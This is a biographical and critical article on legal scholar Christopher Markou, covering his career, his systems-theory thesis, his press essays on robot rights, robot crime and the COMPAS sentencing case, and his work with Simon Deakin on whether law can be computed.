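# Christopher Markou: career and writings on law and artificial intelligence

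## Education, academic posts and research programme

Christopher Markou is a legal scholar who writes about law and artificial intelligence, mainly about legal computability, the question of how far a computer can carry out legal reasoning and make legal decisions. Markou took a doctorate at the University of Cambridge in 2018, stayed as a research fellow, and by 2026 had moved to the School of Law at the University of Nottingham. Markou's writings range from essays for the general press in 2017, through a 2020 book edited with Simon Deakin, to a 2026 article on software that forecasts court rulings. In the academic work, Markou accepts that software can do a good deal of legal work but doubts that a legal system could hand its central decisions to software and still be a legal system.

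### Degrees and the doctoral thesis

Markou has a BA (2007) and an MA (2009) from the University of Toronto, an LLB (the English undergraduate law degree) from the University of Manchester (2010 to 2013), and a PhD from Cambridge (October 2014 to August 2018). An undated staff profile from Aston University, where Markou held a post at some point after the PhD, lists these degrees. Deakin, a Cambridge professor who works on labour law and company law, supervised the PhD, and Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded it. Markou was already writing for the press during the PhD, and a HuffPost author page describes Markou as a PhD candidate working on technology's impact on the legal system.

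The thesis's subtitle, "A Systems-Theoretical Analysis", refers to the systems theory of law, which Markou was still using in 2026. The theory comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw modern society as a set of specialised systems, including law, politics, the economy and science. On Luhmann's account, law consists of communications such as statutes, pleadings, contracts and judgments. Each belongs to law because it connects to other legal communications, and all of them use a single distinction, legal or illegal. That distinction alone cannot settle a case, so law also relies on doctrines, rules and standards of evidence, which Luhmann called programmes, to determine whether a given set of facts is legal or illegal. Courts and legislatures keep changing the programmes, but the distinction remains the same. Luhmann called a system that makes its own parts out of its own parts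 "autopoietic", a term from biology.

Law still responds to the outside world. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, a working paper that restates the theory, Markou (2026) explains that law takes in outside events by translating them into its own terms. If a new drug injures some of its users, for example, medical researchers record a rate of side effects, but the injuries enter the legal system only when somebody brings a claim. A court then asks legal questions, namely whether the maker owed a duty and breached it, and expert witnesses turn the medical findings into evidence.

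Luhmann also distinguished two kinds of expectation, a distinction that matters for Markou's later writing on prediction. People revise a cognitive expectation when events contradict it, as a forecaster does after a wrong forecast, but they keep a normative expectation, such as the rule against stealing, even when someone breaks it. Law deals in normative expectations, and Markou argues that it needs time to do so, because trials, appeals and the slow build-up of precedent let a legal system keep its rules under pressure and still change them when necessary.

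The thesis applies this to the familiar complaint that law lags behind technology. In *Law and Artificial Intelligence*, Markou (2018) hypothesises that the lag is an advantage. Law can respond to a new technology only by adjusting its own concepts and procedures. This is slow, since judges work by precedent and analogy and each step has to fit what came before. But the slowness also stops law from simply adopting the categories of engineers or companies, and by keeping its own categories, law can continue to limit the harm that technology does to people. Markou concedes that a system so absorbed in its own terms has less control over other systems. Markou supports the hypothesis with a reading of Anglo-American legal history, finding that legal concepts evolved to meet new technologies and risks.

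Markou contrasts this with a worse outcome, in which the boundary between law and technology breaks down and a "rule of technology" replaces the rule of law. Markou uses artificial intelligence as the case study, arguing that as the same kind of system spreads across industries, governments and courts may lose the ability to regulate after the event, so legal systems have to adapt beforehand.

The two halves of the thesis are in tension. If delay protects law, adapting before the harm arrives gives up some of that protection. The two are consistent only if delay is useful when harm comes slowly enough for courts to see it in individual disputes and correct it, and if AI may not leave them the time. That position is reasonable but weaker than the claim that lag is an advantage in itself. Markou also calls AI an "autopoietic technology", which stretches the term considerably. Luhmann used it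 for social systems made of communications, and software that people build, train and switch off does not obviously qualify.

In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou acknowledges that Luhmann's theory also has a gap. It describes how law reproduces itself but gives no reason to mind if it stopped. Markou therefore turns to the legal theorists Gunther Teubner and Angelo Golia, who look for constitutional limits on power both inside and outside the state, an approach called "societal constitutionalism". A reader who rejects that addition can accept the whole description of law as a system and still be content to see computers replace law.

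### The Leverhulme fellowship and the Cambridge years

Markou moved straight from the doctorate to a Leverhulme Early Career Fellowship at the Cambridge Faculty of Law. The Leverhulme Trust is a British charity that funds research. According to Times Higher Education, its early career scheme covers the salaries of researchers at the start of their academic careers. *First Leverhulme Early Career Fellowship for School of Law explores sustainable methods*, a University of Surrey press release (Butler, 2019), describes fellows as using the time for a substantial piece of publishable work. The Surrey fellow, Marton Ribary, was looking for workable ways to put legal language into a form that machines can process. The trust funded Ribary's project at about the same time as Markou's research into whether law could be made computable.

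The Centre for Business Research's *Annual Report* for 2018–19 places the award after the completion of the PhD "in the autumn of 2018". Aston dates the degree 1 August and the Cambridge repository dates the thesis 21 August, but the difference does not affect the order of events. Markou was also an affiliated lecturer, a title Cambridge gives to people who teach for a faculty without holding one of its established lectureships. Some speaker biographies shorten this to "Lecturer".

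The Centre for Business Research, an institute at Cambridge directed by Deakin, studies what drives economic growth and how law and regulation affect firms. It opened in 1994 with money from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder. That core grant ended in 2005, and the centre has since relied entirely on individual grants and contract research, according to its *Annual Report* for 2023–24. Markou's title there, research associate, is not a job. The centre gives it to people who work on its projects without otherwise holding a position in it, and to former staff who stay involved. In 2018–19 the centre had 16 research staff and listed Markou separately, among its associates, under the Faculty of Law.

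Markou held two other roles during the fellowship. A profile by Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, written by early 2020, lists Markou as director of the AI, Law & Society LLM, a master's degree in law at King's College London. CogX, a technology festival, gives the title as "Course Director", and neither source dates the role. The Trust & Technology Initiative also lists Markou as a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts, a charity with broad social interests whose fellows are members with no research duties. In 2019 Markou was in talks with the society about a series of public "town hall" meetings on AI, to run in 2020. The Centre for Business Research also reports that Markou worked with law firms, technology companies and government departments in several countries, and was invited to give a keynote address at a Basque Government conference on technology and employment in October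 2019.

### What the fellowship set out to study

The fullest statement of the research programme is on the website of the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), a Cambridge body that brings academics together with people in government. It starts from tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but cannot write down. On this view, digital technology has made it possible to encode some of that knowledge, as the Jacquard loom did in the early nineteenth century. Silk weavers had known their craft through practice and passed it on through a guild. In the loom, a chain of punched cards held the pattern and controlled which threads were raised for each pass of the shuttle, so much of the weavers' skill became part of the machine.

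Machine learning makes the comparison with lawyers plausible. An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer has written. In machine learning, developers instead fit a statistical model to many past examples. To forecast rulings in tax disputes, for example, they collect decided cases and record the facts and result of each. The program predicts the result of each case, compares its predictions with the real results, and slightly adjusts the weight it gives each fact to reduce the error. After many rounds, it applies the final weights to a new case. Nobody needs to state, or even know, the rule that the judges were following.

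A new ruling affects a machine learning model differently from the way it affects precedent. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou quotes the Oxford researcher Reuben Binns's remark that in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". A single supreme court judgment can immediately displace a hundred earlier rulings, but it is only one more data point in a model fitted to them. Developers can, however, retrain the model on recent cases or give the new ruling extra weight, and users can give a current language model the text of the ruling along with their question. The remark therefore applies better to the statistical forecasting tools Markou had in mind than to AI in general.

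LegalTech, software sold to do or support legal work, is the commercial side of the same development. In 2019 the Centre for Business Research listed modelling litigation risk as one use, and noted that data analytics already informed decisions on probation, policing and credit. It expected data analytics to be used next in adjudication, where a court or tribunal decides disputes and gives reasons, and reported that several jurisdictions were already testing this use.

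CSaP's statement of the programme acknowledges the case for wider use of algorithms, which promise large gains in speed and accuracy and might remove some of the biases in human judgment. They might even be essential for supervising automated markets, such as high-speed securities trading, where no human regulator could keep up. The drawback is a loss of self-government. If law were only an elaborate set of rules, a machine could perhaps apply most of them, but Markou suspects that "there might be some irreducible quality" to legal concepts and social facts which computation cannot fully capture. The fellowship's practical question is therefore whether computers should be barred from some decisions altogether, and how anyone could define and defend that list when courts and governments are short of money and tempted by efficiency.

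At this stage the argument rests on a "might", and an irreducible quality that nobody has specified is weak ground for a ban. The loom comparison suggests a firmer objection. Anyone could check the machine's silk against the design, but a legal decision has no such design to check against because, as Markou puts it in the 2026 paper, the legal system itself produces the "ground truth" for a legal classification. Even if a program agrees with past judges 95% of the time, the judges may have been wrong, or the next case may call for a change in the rule. This objection does not depend on legal reasoning having a mysterious quality or on machines being bad at it.

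Markou also wanted to move the debate away from bias. In December 2019 he hosted a conference at Jesus College, Cambridge. *Lex Ex Machina*, the Trust & Technology Initiative's description of the event, cites a warning by the scholars Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum that the effort to fix biased algorithms is a "seductive diversion", because it turns the question of whether to build a system into a technical puzzle about how to build it. At the conference, LegalTech developers, policy makers, legal academics and scientists discussed whether to build such systems. The conference also raised the problem of lock-in, since a court system that has reorganised itself around a piece of software may find it hard to go back.

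### The announced monograph and the later posts

Two books were planned from this work for 2020. The collection Markou edited with Deakin, *Is Law Computable?*, was published. His first monograph, *Lex Ex Machina: From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, probably never came out, at least under that name, since a search for the title finds no publisher's record. "Legal singularity" is the Canadian legal scholar Benjamin Alarie's term for a future in which more data and better inference leave almost no uncertainty in the law. The monograph's subtitle is also the title of the collection's opening chapter, *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (Deakin and Markou, 2020), and another chapter is called *Ex Machina Lex*. CogX had already combined the two books' titles as "Lex Ex Machina: Is Law Computable?". Some of the material planned for the monograph may have gone into the collection, though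 neither Markou nor the publisher appears to have said so.

There is little information about Markou's posts after 2020. The opening chapter of the collection still lists Markou at the Cambridge Faculty of Law and the Centre for Business Research. No public source gives a start or end date for the post at Aston, and the Aston profile shows only that Markou was taking on doctoral students in law, language and technology. The Centre for Business Research's *Annual Report* for 2024–25 still lists Markou as an associate but, unlike the 2018–19 list, names no university.

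The earliest dated evidence of Markou's affiliation with Nottingham is *Engineered Autopoiesis*, from June 2026, which lists the School of Law there alongside the Cambridge centre. In October 2026, the American law professor Lawrence Solum posted *Markou on Judged in Advance*, a notice of a forthcoming article, on Legal Theory Blog. It lists only Nottingham. SSRN, an online archive of research papers, also lists Nottingham beside Markou's name on Markou and Deakin's *Ex Machina Lex* (2019), but he was at Cambridge when that paper was posted, so the listing must come from a later update to his details. The most likely order is therefore Cambridge, then Aston, then Nottingham, with the last move no later than June 2026.

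## Essays for the general press on robot rights, robot crime and sentencing

As a doctoral student, Markou also wrote for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Three of his essays there, all from the first half of 2017, are about AI and law. In two of them he imagines machines far more capable than any that existed then. The third is about a real prison sentence in Wisconsin, and in it he raises the objection to legal software that he later developed in his academic work.

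### Electronic personhood and copied minds

In January 2017, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee voted 17 to 2 for a draft report that included "electronic personhood" for the most sophisticated robots. Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Companies have it, so they can sign contracts, sue and be sued.

On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which sets out a problem with liability. When a robot injures someone, the victim can usually claim against a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. But a robot that learns from its own experience might do damage that nobody could trace to a particular person, leaving the victim with no one to claim against. Making the robot an insured legal person would give the victim a defendant.

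In "Robots and AI could soon have feelings, hopes and rights", Markou describes the committee's plan but soon turns from liability to a thought experiment. Engineers copy Jane Smith's brain into software that works exactly like the original, and put the copy in a robot. Markou asks whether a contract in Jane's name would bind the copy as well as Jane, who would own her property, and who would be the parent of her children. He also asks on what basis human rights law could deny the copy Jane's rights if it has all her experiences, hopes and fears. Voting is harder still, because a rich candidate could pay for a million copies of one loyal supporter, each with a moral claim to vote. Markou considers giving each copy a fraction of a vote, but does not choose an answer.

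Markou concludes that any liberal human rights regime would almost certainly have to give human rights to "sophisticated AIs" if its philosophical foundations were read strictly. He says people resist this partly because it would make humans less special and partly because they doubt whether values such as equal voting would survive.

The conclusion does not follow from the thought experiment. Markou stipulated that Jane's copy has feelings, but an AI system could be very good at planning or conversation and feel nothing. To extend the argument to AI, Markou would have to say which capacity human rights depend on and then show that the AI has it. If human rights depend only on being human, a strict reading excludes AI.

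The voting puzzle also counts against the conclusion. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch (2019) treat it as a reason not to give AI the full rights of a natural person, since anyone could sway an election by creating voters. They add that legal personhood comes in many forms. Companies can own property but cannot vote or marry, and an AI's legal personhood could consist entirely of obligations. Parliament could therefore have created electronic persons without settling any of Markou's puzzles.

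In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament only asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider electronic personality as one option. More than 150 experts then signed an open letter calling legal personality for robots inappropriate in any form. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 Parliament resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality. The 2017 description of a "smart robot" is now dated because it required "at least a minor physical support", which seems to exclude the chatbots and software agents behind most of the liability questions of 2026. Copying human minds is still speculative.

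Markou ends the essay by complaining that societies have made "no real democratic decisions about technology" and have simply had to cope with whatever arrived. Voters do rarely get a say in whether to have a technology at all, which is the decision he has in mind. But the complaint is overstated, since the essay starts from an elected parliament debating robots, and the EU had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the year before, even if data protection law mostly governs what companies do with technology they have already built.

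### Robot crime and the guilty mind

In "We could soon face a robot crimewave", published in April, Markou (2017) describes law as a system for stabilising people's expectations, much as Luhmann did. People are expected to obey the law because they can choose whether to, for example, keep to the speed limit. Companies also have legal duties, including for the machines they build. Markou thinks the difficulty begins when machines make their own decisions.

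For most serious crimes, the prosecution has to prove both a harmful act and a guilty mind, such as intent to cause harm or knowledge that harm was likely. If a robot kills someone, a court can establish the act, but it is much less clear what would count as intent in a machine. Markou suggests that lawyers might cross-examine the robot, but would also have to examine its code. Asked whether robots can commit crimes, Markou answers "yes", but then describes a killing by a robot as "technically only half a crime". Since such a crime requires both the act and the guilty mind, Markou's own analysis supports a "no", or at most a "not yet".

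Markou's real example is a bot that two London-based artists built to buy random items from the dark web, a hidden part of the internet with markets for illegal goods. It bought cigarettes, a counterfeit Louis Vuitton bag and ten ecstasy pills, among other things. According to Abbott and Sarch, the bot had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week, and a Swiss gallery exhibited its purchases. The police seized everything, then returned all but the ecstasy. Markou asks whether the artists should be liable, and whether it would matter if the bot had "decided" to buy the drugs. The case as described is fairly easy, because a program that picks at random has not decided anything, and anyone who uses one to buy from such a market can foresee that it will buy something illegal.

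Abbott and Sarch, who cite Markou's essay, describe a harder case in which Harvard uses an AI to buy class materials for new students. The AI learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material and has it shipped to student housing, and students die. The programmers had taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen the deaths. A person who did what the AI did might well be guilty of a crime, but no person is guilty here. Abbott and Sarch call this a "Hard AI Crime".

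They argue that courts could still find a guilty mind in some machines. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, in which people who intend a result keep adjusting what they do to bring it about. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, experts could ask whether the car had been looking for ways to make the collision more likely and steering accordingly. If it had, the law could treat the collision as intentional without deciding whether the car was conscious. This is a better answer than Markou's proposal to examine the code, because motives can't simply be read from the weights in a machine learning system. It is less useful in the Harvard case, where the AI was trying to buy supplies and so intended the purchase but not the deaths.

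Markou also asks what 30 years in jail would mean to a machine that does not age or miss its loved ones. Abbott and Sarch reply that punishment, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined it, needs only consequences "normally considered unpleasant". The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, and prison was still a punishment. This shows that a machine's sentence could count as punishment, but Markou was asking what it would achieve. Abbott and Sarch's main answers are that it could express condemnation on behalf of victims and deter developers, owners and users, though the law can usually deter those people by threatening them directly.

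Abbott and Sarch reach a similar view. They conclude that punishing AI is coherent but not justified, because it would require legal personhood for AI, encourage people to treat machines as human, and perhaps lead to further rights, as happened with companies. They would rather the law designate a "Responsible Person" who must supervise each system and faces penalties for failing to do so. For a commercial product this would be the manufacturer or supplier, and otherwise the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. An industry-funded scheme could compensate victims, much as a tax on vaccines in the United States pays for the rare injuries they cause.

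More recent proposals also keep responsibility with people and companies, and none requires putting a robot on trial. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They would choose the type of liability by how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is. The options run from ordinary liability for fault, through strict liability, where the victim need not prove fault, to prohibition. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, but they too call personhood the wrong solution. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by contrast, start from the premise that current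 AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, and warn that laws which depend on intention could leave harm without a legal response.

Markou opens the crime essay with a "suggestion" that robots will be committing "a good chunk" of the world's crime by 2040. Markou gives no source for the forecast, and it is too early to check it. The example that follows, a security robot that ran over a toddler in a California mall, sounds like an accident. The shopping bot, which was an art project in 2015, was a good example, because by 2026 AI agents were making purchases and booking travel with minimal human oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

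### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

In the May essay, Markou discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a risk score from a program called COMPAS. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, treats the program's method as a trade secret. Markou objects that neither Loomis nor his lawyers could examine or challenge the method, and that a judge may defer to a system that seems "all-powerful". Because legal systems depend on transparency and review, he urges people to resist the "black boxing" of the law "forcefully".

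The essay gets several facts wrong, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) shows. Loomis pleaded guilty in a lower court to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, while denying any part in a related drive-by shooting. The Supreme Court did not "convict" him, as Markou writes, but heard an appeal about his sentence and upheld the lower court's refusal to hold a new sentencing hearing. The case therefore has no bearing on Markou's opening worry that AI might be deciding guilt or innocence, or on his later appeal to the value of juries. Markou correctly gives the prison term as six years, though Loomis also received five years of supervision after release.

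Markou also makes COMPAS sound more mysterious than it was. He jokes that the report might include Loomis's browsing habits or skull measurements, since "we don't know". Loomis had the same copy of the report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, mostly about his criminal record, which included 12 previous arrests, and he could dispute any of the answers. It also rated him high on three kinds of risk, each scored from one to ten, but Northpointe kept secret how COMPAS turned the answers into scores. The program did not recommend a sentence, although Markou implies that it did. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

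The Supreme Court turned that warning into a rule. It also barred judges from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely in the community, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Future reports had to carry written cautions, including that the method was secret and that some studies had found COMPAS might rate too many minority offenders as high risk. Markou mentions none of these limits. He cites ProPublica's finding that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as high risk, but leaves out that Northpointe disputed it.

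Markou's main suspicion, that COMPAS may have influenced Loomis's sentence more than the courts admitted, is still a good one. The sentencing judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "high risk to the community" and cited the risk assessment among the reasons for refusing probation. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the same judge said it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the score had carried "little or no weight". Markou asks how anyone can know that. A judge who has seen a high score cannot easily work out what he would have thought without it, and has an obvious reason to say that it made no difference. However, the judge had also relied on the seriousness of the crime and on Loomis's criminal history, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if COMPAS had not been mentioned.

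Markou does not mention the best evidence for the black box objection, which is a separate opinion in the case. The court set limits on COMPAS, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

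Markou concedes that an open-source version of COMPAS that outsiders could review "would be an improvement", and it might be no less accurate. Abrahamson cites a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A judge could check a model like that by hand. Some objections would remain, because even an open model scores a person by what similar people have done. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed offender with no history of violence can get a medium or high score for violence. Markou also questions the point of handing over "uniquely human" matters, and openness would not answer that objection. But the court noted that decisions about treatment and supervision had often rested on a judge's intuition, which nobody can inspect either. An open score that a judge has to discuss in public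 might be easier to challenge than an unexplained hunch.

Markou reports that "several jurisdictions" were testing similar systems in closed trials and could not reveal the details, so this part of the essay is impossible to check. Much of the American use was public, however. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS for its prisons and probation service in 2012, and Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments when sentencing. Markou also mentions VALCRI, a program that searches police records for leads, which West Midlands Police planned to test for three years on about 6.5 million anonymised records. This use is less worrying because detectives can follow up a bad lead and drop it before anyone goes to court.

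### Other press work and public talks

A fourth essay, published in May 2017, was about Neuralink, a company developing implants to connect brains to computers. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'Christopher Markou'* describes Markou as not "overly keen" on the idea. The university republished this essay and the ones on rights and crime. A London research centre on information law republished the sentencing essay, as did the World Economic Forum, which titled it *Why using AI in sentencing criminals might be a bad idea*, though Markou's phrase in the text is "a terrible idea".

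The Trust & Technology Initiative reports that Markou's work has also featured in *Scientific American*, *Newsweek* and *Wired*. It lists keynote talks at the Cheltenham Science Festival, the Hay Festival and the Cambridge Festival of Ideas, among others, but gives no dates or titles. A recording from Markou's doctoral years, *keeping the world at arms length*, is still on SoundCloud. It is about what the Amish can teach other people about technology, and in it Markou calls the effect of computers and robots on work "one of the biggest issues of the 21st century". The Amish are an apt example given Markou's worry about a democratic deficit, since their communities decide together which technologies to allow.

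## The work with Simon Deakin on whether law can be computed

In the essay on Loomis, Markou asked whether a court should rely on software that nobody can inspect. Markou and Deakin, who had supervised Markou's doctorate, asked more broadly whether a computer could do a court's work. They wrote at least four pieces together between 2018 and 2022: a paper on Uber and the history of labour law, two chapters of a book they edited, and an article comparing legal reasoning with machine learning.

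### The 2020 book

Hart Publishing published *Is Law Computable?* in November 2020, with a foreword by the American law professor Frank Pasquale. The contributors first presented their papers at the Cambridge conference in December 2019. In the opening chapter, Deakin and Markou thank the Leverhulme Trust, the Economic and Social Research Council, and a joint British and Japanese programme on AI and society for funding. They present the book as "push-back" against over-enthusiastic accounts of AI in law, and none of its eleven chapters argues for handing courts over to machines.

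Keenan (2022), in *Review of Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou (eds), 'Is Law Computable'*, finds two approaches in the book. Some chapters are about whether AI can simulate or replace legal reasoning, and others about practical problems that data-driven technology already causes for the legal system.

The contributors have different reasons for their doubts. Mireille Hildebrandt argues that lawyers can read a legal text in several ways, so programmers could also turn it into code in several ways. Hildebrandt wants the public and the courts to make that choice instead of software companies. Lyria Bennett Moses expects uneven progress, since programmers can easily code statutes that contain calculations but not open-ended terms such as "reasonableness". Jennifer Cobbe argues that law has long entrenched the power of the wealthy, and that software may only make it better at doing so. John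 Morison worries that governments that can infer what people want from data may stop asking them.

In *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?*, a review article on the book, Samuel concludes that some AI research on law rests on old and discredited ideas of legal knowledge. But a government could install robot judges without a good theory of law, and Samuel still seems to expect them one day, especially if liberal democracies slide into authoritarianism.

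### The case for machine judges, and the reply

Deakin and Markou begin with two views they disagree with. The physicist Max Tegmark describes the legal process as a computation that turns evidence and laws into a decision. He suggests that a "robojudge" could apply the same high standards to every case, without bias, fatigue or gaps in its knowledge. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposes a legal version of the Turing test. He argues that if a program reliably writes opinions that readers find sound, people should accept it regardless of how it produces them, just as they should use a program that reliably diagnoses diseases whether or not they call it intelligent.

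Deakin and Markou also describe the American judge Richard Posner as sympathetic to the idea, which looks like a misreading. Posner wrote that if judges did nothing more than apply clear rules to facts, software would be well on the way to replacing them. He then wondered why "legalists", who think judges should do roughly that, were not AI enthusiasts. This is a jibe at legalists, and it makes sense only if judging involves more than they admit.

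Alarie, a legal scholar and LegalTech entrepreneur, makes the boldest forecast. In a 2016 article, Alarie predicted that people would record ever more of what happens in the world as data, that software would get better at finding patterns in it, and that eventually "disputes over the legal significance of agreed facts will be rare". Two companies might still argue about whether a payment took place, but once they settled that, the legal consequence would be clear. Alarie calls such a legal system "functionally complete". Alarie also says that the doubters will be right until events prove them wrong, which makes the forecast hard to test.

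Deakin and Markou are inconsistent about what the legal singularity requires. Early in the chapter they note that Alarie does not think it needs artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Later they describe it as the product of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more capable machines. That version was easier to dismiss as science fiction in 2020, but better data and pattern recognition could remove a lot of legal uncertainty without one.

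Much of the chapter is a history of this ambition. In 1685 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped that people in a dispute could simply say "Let us calculate". In the nineteenth century Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School, wanted to derive legal principles from reported cases as a scientist would from data. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, replied that the life of the law "has not been logic: it has been experience". In the 1970s and 1980s programmers wrote legal rules into "expert systems", which mostly disappointed, partly because much of what lawyers know is tacit.

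Deakin and Markou think LegalTech developers are repeating Langdell's mistake of treating law as a set of axioms. But they also explain that machine learning starts from examples, not axioms, so the failure of expert systems is weak evidence against machine learning. They further object that every legal problem would need a yes-or-no answer because computers work in ones and zeros. This does not follow, because a computer can store a probability of 0.6 or a ten-page opinion in ones and zeros, just as it stores a colour photograph. The objection is especially odd from followers of Luhmann, who himself drew a binary distinction between legal and illegal.

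Deakin and Markou's better argument is that a court's power to take away someone's money or liberty is legitimate only if the court follows procedures that people accept. They cite Hart's view that even valid law "must in the end be submitted to a moral scrutiny". Their argument is a good answer to Volokh's medical comparison. A diagnostic program is right if the patient has the disease, so a good record may be enough to justify using it. But a court's ruling binds the loser even when the loser has good grounds for thinking it wrong, so the court owes the loser reasons that other people can examine.

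That supports conditions on machine judges more than it supports a ban. Hart was discussing whether people should obey valid laws, and people could ask the same about a machine's ruling. Human judges are not always candid about their reasons either. As Deakin and Markou report, the American legal realists who followed Holmes suspected that judges' published opinions concealed their real grounds. Requiring a machine judge to give reasons and allowing appeals to a human court would answer much of the objection. These conditions would not address a worry that Deakin and Markou raise only at the end, that people may come to accept whatever is "just enough" as just.

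### Legal reasoning as evolution

In *Ex Machina Lex*, the book's second chapter, Markou and Deakin examine how legal reasoning works. They combine systems theory with an evolutionary model of variation, selection and retention. Litigants supply variation by bringing courts facts that differ from those of earlier cases. Judges select by accepting some arguments and rejecting others, and appeal courts select again. Precedent and doctrine retain the results for later courts to use.

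Markou and Deakin accept that much legal reasoning is algorithmic, meaning that it follows defined steps, and that software could take over some of it. One example comes from their earlier working paper, *The Law-Technology Cycle and the Future of Work* (2018), which discusses how to trace stolen bitcoin after its holders have split it up and mixed it with other funds. An old legal rule for bank accounts, "first in, first out", treats each withdrawal as coming from the earliest deposit, and a program can apply the same rule to bitcoin. The rule suits a computer because it leaves little to interpret and bitcoin's public ledger records every transaction.

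Markou and Deakin give two reasons why other legal rules are harder to automate. The first is the "ground truth" problem again. Legal knowledge is reflexive, because courts help to make the categories they apply. If a country's highest court rules that someone is an employee, that person is an employee in law, and companies may rewrite their contracts in response. The second is that legal rules are incomplete. Legislators write them without knowing what kinds of business will exist in twenty years, so courts have to fill the gaps when new situations arise.

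### Employees, contractors and Uber drivers

Markou and Deakin illustrate both points with the distinction between employees and independent contractors, which affects people's employment rights and how they pay tax. They show that economic and political pressures shaped the distinction over time, and argue that automating the decision about who is an employee would hide the political choices in it. The 2018 working paper, which an Italian labour law journal also published, covers much of this history.

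It starts with guild laws. An Elizabethan statute allowed people to carry on a regulated trade only if they had served a seven-year apprenticeship. In *Hobbs v. Young* (1689), a merchant had hired clothworkers to make goods for export. Most of the judges held that the merchant was the one carrying on the trade, since he paid the wages and bore "the loss and hazard". But over time courts also narrowed the statute by exempting trades that had not existed when Parliament passed it, including cotton spinning, where factories then grew quickly. In 1811 the Lord Chief Justice refused to convict the unqualified owner of a textile mill, essentially because a conviction would be inconvenient for the owners of other valuable mills.

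Deakin and Markou see Uber's defence in a London minimum wage case as an updated version of the merchant's argument. In its standard terms, Uber described itself as an intermediary that sold software to drivers, each of whom ran an independent transport business. British law has a category between employee and contractor, the "worker", for people who personally supply labour to someone else's business. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage but not to protection from unfair dismissal.

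In 2016 an employment tribunal put Uber's drivers in this category. It called the idea of 30,000 small businesses linked by a platform "faintly ridiculous", because Uber set the fares, handled complaints and penalised drivers who left the set route. It also held that a driver was working whenever the app was on and the driver was in the authorised area and willing to accept rides. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the drivers in February 2021, a few months after the book appeared.

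Suppose a developer had trained a model in 2010 on past rulings about employment status, recording who chose the hours in each case, who owned the equipment, what the contract called the relationship, and who won. In that model, freedom to choose one's hours would probably have counted towards being a contractor, and so would a clause denying any employment. Uber's drivers had both, so the model might well have classed them as contractors. But the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Autoclenz v. Belcher* gave tribunals more freedom to look behind such clauses, and the tribunal in the Uber case used it.

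The developer could retrain the model after 2011 to give less weight to the written terms. The retrained model would still not count the time when the app was on, because nobody had recorded that in earlier cases. The developer could add it, but only after a tribunal had decided that it mattered.

The problem would be more serious if tribunals deferred to the model. The drivers would lose, the model would appear to have predicted correctly again, and developers would train the next version on the result. Tribunals would never make the ruling that could have corrected the model. Human judges can also repeat a mistake for decades, but a claimant can ask an appeal court to rule that the earlier cases were wrong. A court that treated a forecast of its own decision as the answer would not consider that argument.

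When human judges narrowed the apprenticeship laws to help mill owners, they used the same flexibility that Markou and Deakin want to protect. In the 2018 paper, Deakin and Markou write that the courts "actively colluded" with employers who ignored the rules. The example shows that classifying work involves political choices and gives people a reason to want those choices made openly, but it does not show that judges choose well.

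The paper also complicates Markou's thesis, finished the same year, which treats law's slowness as an advantage. Deakin and Markou argue that law and technology shape each other in cycles. Company law and patents help new technologies spread, but protection against the harm they do comes later, partly because the people harmed find it hard to organise. The Luddites, famous for breaking machines in the 1810s, targeted employers who paid less than the legal wage or ignored apprenticeship rules. By the 1850s, unions in some of the same trades and regions were bargaining with employers. Labour law eventually caught up, but by then the state had executed or imprisoned many of the Luddites' leaders.

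### Language models and new cases

Markou and Deakin also made a claim about what software cannot do, which they developed later in *Evolutionary Interpretation* (2022). There they compare legal change with backpropagation, the step in training a neural network that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Appeals and repeated litigation correct the law's errors in a similar way, so machine learning might help scholars understand how law changes over long periods.

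A judge with a new case has to extend old precedents to facts that nobody has considered before. In *Evolutionary Interpretation*, Deakin and Markou attribute this to "the generative power of natural language" and think machine learning is unlikely to capture it well. They call it "forward-propagation", a term Markou has used since. The name is confusing because engineers already use it for the step in which a neural network turns an input into an output.

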